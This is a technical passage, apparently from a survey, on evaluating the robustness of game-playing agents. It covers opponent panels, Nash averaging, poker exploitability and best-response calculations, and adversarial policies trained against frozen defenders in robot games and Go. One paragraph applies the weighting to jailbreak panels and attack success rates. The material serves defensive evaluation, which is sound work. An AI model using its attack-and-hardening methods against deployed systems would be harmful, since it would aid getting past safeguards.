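Even a panel of one very weak opponent can reveal a failure that doesn't show up in self-play. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents to compete for tiles on a 10 × 10 grid. Throughout training, each won about half its games against the other. But between game 8,000 and game 12,000, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. This was one run of a small game, but the test is so easy to add that there is little reason to skip it.

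Singh then replaced the training partner with the random mover in 20% of games, and the agents' win rate against the random mover averaged 77.1% over ten seeds. This recovery doesn't show that the agents had become robust in general, because they had already trained with the opponent Singh used to test them. Showing that would require a test against an opponent they hadn't trained with.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the code of a program that plays capture-the-flag. The final test had five opponents from training and five held-out ones. With the same language model, ShinkaEvolve won 78.0% of games against familiar opponents and 34.2% against held-out ones, while FAMOU, the researchers' own system, won about 74.3% against familiar opponents, judging by its overall average, and 61.7% against held-out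 ones. A comparison on familiar opponents alone would therefore have ranked ShinkaEvolve above FAMOU, even though FAMOU won more often against held-out ones.

FAMOU adds its best programs to the pool of training opponents and gives extra weight to whichever opponent it does worst against. The researchers equalized only the number of rewriting steps, and FAMOU used more computation than its rivals, so variety among opponents may not explain the entire difference. In early experiments, scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games. A panel with many opponents and few games against each may therefore produce a ranking that is mostly noise.

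Melting Pot is the largest panel of this kind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original version, which has more than 80 test scenarios from 21 games. To create the unfamiliar players for each scenario with little effort, the designers choose a behavior, write a reward that encourages it, train agents on that reward and check that they behave as intended. In one game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, players collect resources before challenging each other. The designers trained agents that specialize in each of the three throws, so a defender that plays Paper is guaranteed to meet an opponent that plays Scissors.

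The panel revealed failures that did not show up in training scores. In two games that reward coordination, agents trained to maximize the group's total reward did about as well in self-play as agents trained to maximize their own. But the group-reward agents had learned only to cooperate, and uncooperative players exploited them in the test scenarios.

A score against a panel is hard to interpret without knowing what scores were possible. Leibo and colleagues therefore trained "exploiters" directly on each test scenario and used their scores as a rough upper limit, and those of a randomly acting agent as a rough lower limit. In capture-the-flag, the ordinary agents scored far below the exploiters. In some other competitive games, the exploiters didn't get the highest score. The panel's players were strong from the start, so an exploiter learning from scratch had difficulty improving against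 them, while agents in self-play had faced opponents that improved as they did. An exploiter's low score may thus reflect a poor training schedule.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) tested AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, against both co-trained adversaries and a panel of held-out opponents. AlphaStar trained in a league that produced almost 900 players over 44 days, including exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. The exploiters did worse over time, which is as ambiguous as a falling attack success rate. To help determine whether the main agents had become more robust, the researchers also played them against held-out agents trained to follow particular human strategies. The main agents improved against these as well, which suggests that they had.

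But those held-out agents were fairly similar to the training opponents. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and its later training penalized departures from human play. It also played real people online and ranked above 99.8% of human players. But its opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that the games did not measure how well someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Some top players beat it easily with uncommon strategies, such as building defensive towers next to its base.

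AlphaStar's smaller experiments also show why an average over a panel is not enough. Plain self-play had an Elo rating (the system used in chess) of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for self-play mixed with games against past versions. But its lowest win rate against any past version was 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

### Weighting a panel with near-duplicates

The result of a panel depends on how many opponents of each kind it includes. Hopper's eight holdout tests are an example, although they vary physics rather than adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues compared robots trained with three adversaries to robots trained under randomly varied mass and friction. The first group averaged 1,598 on the holdout tests and the second averaged 1,636, a difference of 2%.

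But the eight tests fall into two groups, with similar results within each. On five of them, the robots trained with three adversaries scored about 2,190 and the others about 1,610. On the remaining three, they scored about 600 and 1,680, respectively. Weighting the two groups equally gives averages of 1,398 and 1,646 for the same robots, and the difference grows to 15%.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, analyze this problem with three players who beat each other in a cycle, plus a copy of one of them. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors panel contains Rock, Paper and two copies of Scissors. Rock's average score is then (0 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or +0.25, while Paper's is −0.25 and Scissors' is still 0. Rock appears to be the best throw only because the panel includes Scissors twice.

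Their solution, Nash averaging, treats the evaluation as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a mixture of defenders to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mixture of tests to minimize it. The equilibrium mixture of tests supplies the weights. When there are several equilibria, the method uses the most even one, so exact copies split the weight that one copy would get. In the example, Rock and Paper each get a third and each copy of Scissors gets a sixth, which gives all three throws the correct score of 0.

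The same method works for attacks. Suppose a panel contains four rewordings of one jailbreak and a single unrelated attack. Defender X blocks only the four rewordings, and defender Y blocks only the unrelated attack. With a plain average, the attack success rate is 20% against X and 80% against Y. Nash averaging gives the unrelated attack half the weight and each rewording an eighth, so the rate is 50% against both defenders.

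These weights depend on which defenders are compared, so adding a third can change the scores of the first two. If X is the only defender, all the weight falls on the one attack that beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues also show that a tiny change in the data can make the weights jump. This matters for *near*-duplicates, because their measured success rates will differ slightly by chance.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that it can't give important tasks more weight. If one jailbreak is circulating in thousands of versions, the copies may fairly reflect what the defender will face. By contrast, *Deviation Ratings* (2025) considers it an advantage that copies make no difference, because evaluators can then include all their data without pruning it first. It proposes a more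 general rating that keeps this property.

Someone testing a single defender can usually use a simpler rule. Before the test, they can group the attacks into families and decide how much weight each family gets. Afterwards, they can average the results within each family and then take the weighted average across families. They should also report the result for the worst family. Adding rewordings of one attack barely changes that result, and it is closer to what a determined adversary would achieve, because an adversary doesn't have to use a representative mix of attacks.

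### Weaknesses that every run shares

Cross-play can only reveal a weakness that at least one run's adversary has learned to exploit. If a training method always produces adversaries that throw Rock, ten runs yield ten defenders that throw Paper and beat the adversaries from every run. The cross-play gap is zero because each defender does as well against other runs' adversaries as against its own, yet all ten would lose every game to an adversary that throws Scissors.

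Changing more than the random seed between training runs may not make cross-play a harder test. Wolski and colleagues trained agents for a cooperative game with 22 versions of one algorithm, which differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule and the type of neural network. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own training partners. Among the rest, agents that had not trained together scored 4.89 on average when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that different seeds are a reasonable substitute for independently written versions, at least for this algorithm and game.

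This result is good for cooperation, because future partners are supposed to agree on an algorithm in advance, and a habit that every version shares helps them work together. But an adversary doesn't agree on an algorithm with the defender, so when testing a defender, many versions of one method may add little variety beyond what different random seeds already provide.

Pairing agents from different methods is better than pairing agents from the same one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) runs such tournaments in laser tag and car racing, pitting MAESTRO against six other methods on maps and tracks that none of them trained on. But separately developed systems can share a flaw, as many Go programs did, and a tournament among them may never expose it. Handmade panels of opponents avoid some of these shared flaws, but they cover only the strategies their designers thought of.

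*VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, uses both cross-play and a test that freezes an agent, trains a new opponent specifically to beat it, and records the highest win rate the opponent reaches. An opponent trained this way can discover a winning strategy even if no earlier player used it.

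## Measuring the worst-case opponent in poker

In two-player poker, a tester can calculate the best response to a frozen program, meaning the opponent that wins the most against it on average, instead of choosing a sample of opponents. The game is zero-sum, with known rules and a finite number of situations, and the program chooses each action with a fixed probability in each situation. The best response's average winnings are therefore the most the program can lose on average to any held-out adversary, including those nobody has invented yet.

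Most of this research uses two-player Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet in four rounds. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of their remaining chips.

### Exploitability and NashConv

Exploitability, the shortfall of a single strategy against a best response, has a counterpart for pairs of strategies called NashConv. It adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player stays the same. If the players use strategies a and b, and u₁ and u₂ are their average winnings, then

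NashConv(a, b) = [max u₁(a′, b) − u₁(a, b)] + [max u₂(a, b′) − u₂(a, b)],

where a′ and b′ range over all possible strategies. In a zero-sum game, u₁(a, b) and u₂(a, b) cancel. What remains is the sum of the two best responses' winnings, so a tester can compute NashConv without knowing the value of the game.

Suppose a player throws Rock half the time, Paper a quarter of the time, and Scissors a quarter of the time. The best response, Paper, earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game, so the mixture's exploitability is 0.25. If both players use the mixture, each could gain 0.25 by switching to Paper, so NashConv is 0.5.

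If the second player switches to Paper, that player has nothing more to gain, but the first could go from losing 0.25 to winning 1 by throwing Scissors, a gain of 1.25. NashConv is therefore 1.25, the sum of the mixture's exploitability (0.25) and that of always playing Paper (1). Most of the first player's possible gain comes from the weakness of the second player's strategy, so someone testing a single defender should report what a best response wins from that defender, not what the defender could gain.

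Papers also differ by a factor of two in how they define the exploitability of a strategy pair. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, while Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use the undivided sum.

### Calculating an exact best response

An opponent playing the best response can't see the program's private cards, but it knows how likely the program is to bet with each hand, so it can draw conclusions from each bet. Suppose the pot holds 2 chips and the program bets 1 more. The program's hands are equally likely to be weak or strong, and the opponent's hand beats all the weak ones and loses to all the strong ones. If the program bets every strong hand and a third of its weak ones, a quarter of its bets are bluffs. Calling then wins 3 chips a quarter of the time and loses 1 chip otherwise, for an average of zero. If the program bluffs with half its weak hands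 instead, a third of its bets are bluffs, and calling earns an average of 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3, or a third of a chip.

A best-response calculation extends this reasoning to the whole game, working backward from the end of each hand:

1. At each possible ending, it takes the payoff against every hand the program could hold, weights it by the probability of getting there with that hand, and adds up the results.
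2. At the program's decisions and whenever new cards appear, it adds the values of the branches.
3. At the opponent's decisions, it keeps only the most valuable option.

The total at the start of the game is how much the best response wins. The tester computes this total once for each seat and averages the two results.

Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so visiting every one would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to just over a day on 72 processors. Their program walks a much smaller tree that contains only what both players can see, and handles all of a player's possible private hands (up to 1,326) together at each point. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting the hands by strength made the payoffs 7.7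 times faster to compute, and treating equivalent suits alike shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces that take about four and a half minutes each.

### Exploitability of competition programs

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues applied the method to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750, and by professionals' rule of thumb a strong player should aim to win at least 50.

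| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper ranked first but was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9, about as much as GGValuta did, but a best response could win 399 from PULPO. It still won the event that rewarded taking the most money from the other entrants. Its designers had accepted higher exploitability in return for better results against weak opponents, of which the competition had many.

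These figures are upper limits on what an adversary can win. The best response is calculated using every probability in the program's strategy, and Johanson and colleagues think an adversary without that knowledge is unlikely to win as much.

### Overfitting to a simplified game

Limit hold'em was too large for these programs' developers to solve directly, so they solved a simplified version, called an abstraction, which groups similar hands and makes both players treat every hand in a group alike. A common method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which two players play each other repeatedly and shift toward the actions that would have worked better. Their average strategies approach an equilibrium of the simplified game.

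Johanson and colleagues measured how exploitable such strategies were in the real game as CFR ran for billions of iterations. Exploitability fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, even though it kept falling in the simplified game used for training. They describe this as a form of overfitting.

Rock-paper-scissors can produce the same curve. Suppose a developer simplifies the game by removing Scissors, and the defender gradually learns to throw Paper more often and Rock less.

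| Share of Paper | Exploitability without Scissors | Exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9/10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the defender throws Paper up to two-thirds of the time, its main weakness is that it throws Rock too often, which an opponent can exploit in either game. Above that share, its main weakness is to Scissors, and training can't correct this because the simplified opponent never throws Scissors. In poker, the simplified opponent can't tell apart hands in the same group, and a defender can come to rely on that limitation, which real opponents don't share.

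Another result suggests that solving the simplified game exactly is the wrong goal. Johanson and colleagues trained some strategies on a slightly incorrect version of the game that gave the winner a bonus. A 7% bonus reduced exploitability in the real game from 267.2 to 261.4. They suggest that the bonus may mask some of the errors that the simplification causes.

Making the simplified game more detailed usually did help. In earlier work on a toy poker game, grouping hands more finely sometimes made strategies much more exploitable. In limit hold'em, however, exploitability fell steadily as the simplified game grew, for all four ways of grouping hands that the researchers tried. Developers can therefore use the most detailed simplified game their computing resources allow, save versions of the strategy during training, and keep the one that is least exploitable in the real game. Choosing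 a version this way doesn't overfit to a test set, because the exploitability calculation already covers every opponent.

The same problem can arise when an agent learns its own model of the game. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains agents with a learned model but computes NashConv in the true game. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) solves a learned simplification and measures the resulting strategy in the original game. It also tests the learned grouping of situations separately from the learned rules of play, which helps identify the source of the problem when a strategy is exploitable.

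### Exploiting one opponent without losing to the rest

A best response is the extreme case of a player trained against one opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured how such players do against other opponents. The researchers typically recorded 5 million hands of a program's play, modeled the program from how often it took each action, and calculated a best response to the model in a simplified game. They did this for seven programs, then played each response against all seven and against CFR5, a program close to equilibrium.

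The response to a program called A60 won 2,170 per hand from it, in the same units as before, but lost between 305 and 701 per hand to each of the seven other opponents. A60 was a poor program, yet it beat every response built for a different opponent. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from running the same method on the same simplified game for different lengths of time. Even so, the response to S1399 won only 75 per hand from S1239, compared with 106 for the response built for S1239.

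The paper instead proposes the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the player most, then finds an equilibrium of this modified game. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any p above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

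Suppose the model of a rock-paper-scissors opponent always throws Rock. If p is below 1/3, the restricted Nash response throws all three options equally often. If p is above 2/3, it always throws Paper, which wins 1 per game from the model but also has an exploitability of 1. In between, it throws Paper two-thirds of the time and Rock one-third, which wins 0.67 per game from the model and lowers exploitability to 0.33. Johanson and colleagues found a similar pattern in poker, where giving up a little profit against the model greatly reduced exploitability.

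For their main comparison, they chose p for each opponent so that exploitability in the simplified game was about 100. The table shows what each strategy won from its target and its average result against the other seven opponents, calculated from the published match results.

| Target | Best response: target | Others | Restricted Nash response: target | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
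| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the winnings from the two weakest programs and little from the last three. All of them won on average against opponents they were not built for, but CFR5 won more than each of them against those same opponents. For example, CFR5 averaged 51 against the seven opponents other than A60, compared with 7 for the restricted response to A60. The paper's own averages include the target, which hides this shortfall.

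A player can recover some of that loss by choosing among several responses as it plays. Johanson and colleagues built responses to four programs and let an algorithm switch between them during matches of 1,000 hands. They tested this player on those four programs and on two held-out ones that other teams had developed independently. With restricted responses, it won more from both held-out programs than CFR5 did. With best responses, it beat CFR5's average on the four training programs, but only because it won so much from A80, and it did poorly against the held-out programs.

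### Two tests of the same agents can disagree

Lanctot and colleagues compared a fixed panel of opponents with a worst-case calculation in Leduc poker, a miniature game with a six-card deck, one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. The panel consisted of a random player, a strategy from 500 iterations of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), and a version of that strategy that always took its most likely action.

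The poker experiments compared three methods. In neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), an agent learns best responses and also trains a network to imitate its own average past behavior. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly computes a best response to a mixture of earlier policies and adds it to the set. The third method was the faster, ten-level version of PSRO that had reduced the cross-play gap in laser tag. NFSP ended with lower exploitability than the other two, but both of them won more from the fixed players.

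Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP learns a more accurate average strategy for situations late in a hand, where PSRO is less precise because it mixes whole policies. But PSRO trains its policies to exploit other players' flaws, so they may be better at recognizing weak play. The best version of NFSP also differed between the two tests. The agent sometimes plays its current best response instead of its average strategy, and the best rate for doing so was 0.1 for low NashConv and 0.5 for winning against either the random player or the CFR strategy.

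A panel of excellent opponents can also miss most of an agent's weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than random play at 4.74. A nearly perfect equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips per game from it, only about 30% of what a best response would have won.

### Exact measurements in larger games

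Leduc has 936 information states, or situations a player can tell apart. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that results from such small games are a poor guide to large ones. An agent in Leduc visits the same few situations repeatedly and can learn precise probabilities for each, whereas in a large game it has to play well in a huge number of situations it never saw in training.

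They released software that computes exact exploitability for five larger games in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states. The standard software library ran out of memory on all five.

Rudolph and colleagues used this to compare seven reinforcement learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then retrained the best five settings with ten new seeds. The new seeds matter because the best of the 50 settings will have scored well partly by luck.

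Three general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's probabilities directly toward actions that earn more, had the lowest exploitability. Of the methods specialized for games with hidden information, NFSP approached them in some cases but usually did worse, and PSRO was mostly uncompetitive. Matches between the agents gave a similar ranking this time. Many researchers had believed that ordinary self-play fails in these games and that agents need the specialized methods.

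A poorly chosen setting may partly explain the earlier belief. Policy gradient methods can include a bonus for behaving randomly. The best values for this bonus in these games were between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries were between 0 and 0.01. An agent with too small a bonus may become predictable, and a best response gains a lot against predictable play in games with hidden information.

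The comparison is limited because four of the five games are similar, the researchers tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and early experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with longer runs. Even the good agents were far from unbeatable. One of the policy gradient methods had an approximate exploitability of about 0.20 in a version of hidden Hex, equivalent to an opponent winning 60% of games if none are drawn. Methods that store a separate strategy for every situation reduced exploitability to about 0.001 in the same game.

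Other work on game-playing agents is now starting to use exact calculations. *NashDreamer* uses Rudolph and colleagues' software for hidden tic-tac-toe. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also measures exact exploitability, because a brittle agent can score well against fixed opponents by exploiting their particular flaws.

### Local best response

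No-limit hold'em can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheaper test called local best response (LBR), which plays against the program and looks only one action ahead:

1. LBR starts by treating every private hand the program could hold as equally likely.
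2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
3. It estimates the value of calling and of several bet sizes, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that nobody bets again after that.
4. It takes the most valuable action, or folds if none has a positive value.

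For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips, LBR has nothing to call, and it would win 55% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 5.5 chips. If LBR bets 10 instead, the program folds 40% of its hands, and LBR beats the remaining, stronger hands 45% of the time. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10), or 6.1 chips, so LBR bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested two earlier competition programs and the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. The top three programs in 2016 were separated by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand in their matches. LBR won more than 3 big blinds per hand from every program it faced, over four times what each would have lost by always folding.

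LBR's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. It plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than the best response, but it can win much less. Against a player who always calls, the best response waits for all the cards and then bets everything whenever it is the favorite, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When it had to wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, it won 49. Waiting made a proportionally larger difference against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, where LBR's winnings rose from 574 to 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

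LBR can even lose to an exploitable program. Lisý and Bowling tested one that distinguished every hand but had trained with only a few bet sizes. When LBR used only those sizes, it lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response with the same sizes would have won 90. When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The program had again overfit to a simplified game, this time with too few bet sizes rather than too few distinctions between hands.

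Lower bounds are also a weak basis for ranking programs. LBR won 3,302 from Act1 and 4,020 from Slumbot, and Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable in their experiments. But Act1's true exploitability could be higher than Slumbot's if LBR missed more of Act1's weaknesses than of Slumbot's.

### Learned best responses

LBR depends on a rule of thumb designed for poker. Timbers and colleagues replace that rule with an opponent that learns, so the test can work in almost any two-player zero-sum game. Freezing the defender makes it part of the environment, so the opponent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

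The method, approximate best response, combines a neural network with search. Before each move, it samples the defender's hidden cards many times, using the defender's own probabilities to work out which cards are likely. It simulates play from each sample, and the network estimates the value of positions where a simulation stops early. The opponent then chooses its move according to which options the search explored most. After the games, the network trains to predict those choices and the final results, which improves the next round of searches.

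In Leduc, the learned opponent found 93% of the A2C agent's NashConv (4.46 out of 4.78) but only 86% of a random player's. The table compares it with LBR on simple strategies in full-size hold'em, with NashConv in big blinds.

| Strategy | Exact | Learned opponent | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The paper describes this game as limit hold'em in one place and no-limit in another. It must be limit, because the exact figure for always calling is twice the 1.163 big blinds that Johanson, Waugh and colleagues calculated for limit hold'em.

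Neither method is better in general. LBR assumes that nobody bets after its next action, which is exactly right against a player who always calls. Beating a random player requires planning several moves ahead, which LBR doesn't do. Since both methods give lower bounds, a tester can run both and keep the higher result, allowing for sampling error.

In Leduc, calculating an exact best response took 30 millionths of a second and learning one took 150 seconds, so an exact calculation is preferable whenever it is feasible. A learned opponent can also fail completely. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' method learned to beat a version of an agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Those later versions could be beaten, since the chess program Stockfish still defeated the agent when run at its strongest settings. The researchers think that their opponent,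 which started from random weights, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting it from a network trained on the agent's own games.

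## Training a new adversary against a frozen defender

Most games are too large for a tester to compute an exact best response, but the tester can still freeze the defender and train a new adversary to beat it. Researchers have used this method to evaluate poker programs, and it can also test a defense.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the defender, so that every adversary faces the same opponent.
2. Fix what the adversary can see and do, following the claim under test.
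3. Choose the adversary's starting point, which can be random weights, an early version of an old adversary, or the finished old adversary.
4. Set a budget, stated as a share of the compute or timesteps that went into the defender.
5. Train several adversaries with different random seeds, keep the strongest and score it again on fresh games.
6. Plot the adversary's success against the compute it has used, because the final result alone can mislead.

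*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) argues that a frozen defender is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. A defender that keeps learning after release needs a different test, in which both sides can adapt to each other.

Tseng and colleagues define a Go program's training-compute robustness as the smallest amount of compute that can train an adversary to beat the program at a chosen rate, when the adversary uses no more compute per move than the program does. A successful attack sets an upper limit on this amount, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, since another training method might have succeeded.

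If the chosen win rate is half of all games, an adversary needs no more training compute than the defender used, since repeating the defender's training would produce an equally good player. An adversary's success is therefore most worrying when it used a small fraction of the defender's compute, because it is then unlikely to have won by becoming the better player overall.

### Where the adversary starts

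Training an adversary from random weights avoids any bias toward known attacks. Gleave and colleagues expect it to start far from any local equilibrium that self-play has reached, so it can find strategies that small changes to a familiar opponent would miss. But this training takes a lot of compute, and the adversary may never win a game to learn from, as probably happened in chess.

A new adversary initialized from the final checkpoint of an old one starts with an attack that used to work. This makes it a good test of whether the defense blocks a whole type of attack or just one version. However, training may only adjust the old attack and never find a different one. Starting from an earlier checkpoint is a compromise, since the adversary can already win some games but its strategy isn't yet fixed.

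Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries starting from both finished and early versions of old ones. All those that started from a finished adversary found further versions of its attack. Of the two that started from an early version, one found a different kind of attack and the other found another version of the familiar one. Two adversaries are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to try more than one starting point.

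If an adversary is trained from an earlier one, the earlier one's training also counts toward its compute budget. The early version took 164 GPU-days to train and the finished one took 2,223, and Tseng and colleagues include these amounts in the compute total for each adversary built on those versions. A tester could reasonably leave them out only if real attackers could download the old adversary for free.

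### Adversaries for simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps (moments at which the players act). For each of these defenders, Gleave's team trained five adversaries from random weights with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept the best. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as its defender. It could play against the defender but not inspect the defender's weights, and it received a reward only at the end of each game.

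In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the frozen runner, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

When the researchers hid its opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which won 78%. So the adversary had won by adopting positions that disrupted the runner's behavior, not by blocking well.

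The researchers then hardened the runner with more training, either against the adversary alone or against a mix of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. AIhub's summary of the work, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), describes the mixed version. The runner trained for another 20 million timesteps, as many as the adversary had, and played half its games against each opponent.

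The adversary's win rate fell to about 10% against both hardened runners. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The runner with mixed training did better, but it lost 57% of its games against the ordinary blocker, somewhat more than before hardening.

But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, new adversaries beat both hardened runners at least as often as the old adversary had beaten the original. The hardened runners' gain of more than 75 percentage points against the old adversary did not carry over to the new ones. The new adversaries did have to win differently, by lying flat and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening had at least blocked attacks that work by confusion alone, and they suggest training against a growing pool of adversaries.

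### Hardened defenders that nobody attacked again

Some researchers have tested hardened defenders without repeating the attack. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied four robot games and the strategy game StarCraft II. Their attack rewards the adversary for lowering the defender's score as well as for raising its own. This matters in StarCraft II because the rewards they used there are not zero-sum. Their adversary won 98% of games against an undefended StarCraft agent, while an adversary trained with Gleave and colleagues' method won 31%.

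They then hardened one copy of the agent against each adversary and tested both copies against both. The table gives the share of games that each copy won or tied.

| StarCraft II agent hardened against | Tested against the weaker adversary | Tested against the stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker adversary | 87% | 4% |
| The stronger adversary | 99% | 89% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should train against the stronger adversary. The 4% result is good evidence that training against the weaker one gave narrow protection. But both adversaries had trained against the original agent, and they report no new adversary trained against a hardened one. Despite the 99% and 89% results, a hardened agent could therefore still be completely vulnerable to a new adversary trained against it, as Gleave and colleagues found with their hardened runners.

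Several of the same researchers later made this criticism in *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which says that a new adversary can easily get past this kind of retraining. *PATROL* also shows that repeating the retraining in rounds need not converge, even in simple two-player zero-sum games. It instead proposes a training method that searches for a Nash equilibrium, and proves that the method reaches one in the limit. Real training stops earlier, so a defender trained this way still needs testing.

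### Population-based training as a defense

Czempin and Gleave tested whether training against many opponents protects a defender from new adversaries. In their version of population-based training, the defender and a group of opponents take turns learning, and the opponents differ only in their random starting weights. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues, they trained every opponent for as many timesteps as the defender.

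The researchers trained five defenders with different seeds for each setting, then attacked each one with three new adversaries, for 15 attacks per setting. The defenders trained for 25 million timesteps and the adversaries for up to 50 million. They wanted to know how long an adversary had to train before it outperformed its defender.

One of the two games was laser tag, with an added rule that a tagged player loses a point, which makes the game zero-sum. Both players have the same role, so an adversary with an average score above zero is beating the defender. Against defenders trained by self-play, adversaries reached a score above zero in fewer than 15 million timesteps on average, or 60% of the defender's own training. Results varied widely, and some self-play defenders were hard to beat.

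Czempin and Gleave then tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Adversaries generally took longer to exploit the defender as the population grew, but the trend was noisy and each increase helped less. They needed almost twice as long against a defender trained with 80 opponents as against one trained by self-play.

The comparison had reversed by the end of training, at 50 million timesteps. Adversaries of population-trained defenders kept improving and eventually won on average, while those facing self-play defenders got worse after about 20 million timesteps. This decline was probably due to unstable adversary training, and an attacker could have avoided it by keeping an earlier version. Scoring each adversary at its best saved version would prevent the decline from making self-play look like the better defense.

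With 80 opponents, the defense also takes 81 times as much compute to train as self-play does for the same number of defender timesteps, and it makes the attack take almost twice as long. A report should compare the adversary's training with both the defender's own training and the total used by the defender and its opponents, because the two percentages can be very different. Here the attack needed roughly 30 million timesteps, which is 120% of the defender's own training but only 1.5% of the 2,025 million timesteps in the total. Czempin and Gleave think the extra compute is often tolerable, partly because a developer can limit how many games an outsider plays against the defender.

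The other game, Simple Push, gave a clearer result with far fewer opponents. Two players move around a plane with two landmarks. Only one player knows which landmark is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The adversary played the informed role, so it could mislead the defender. Against self-play defenders, it scored almost twice as much as their training partners had.

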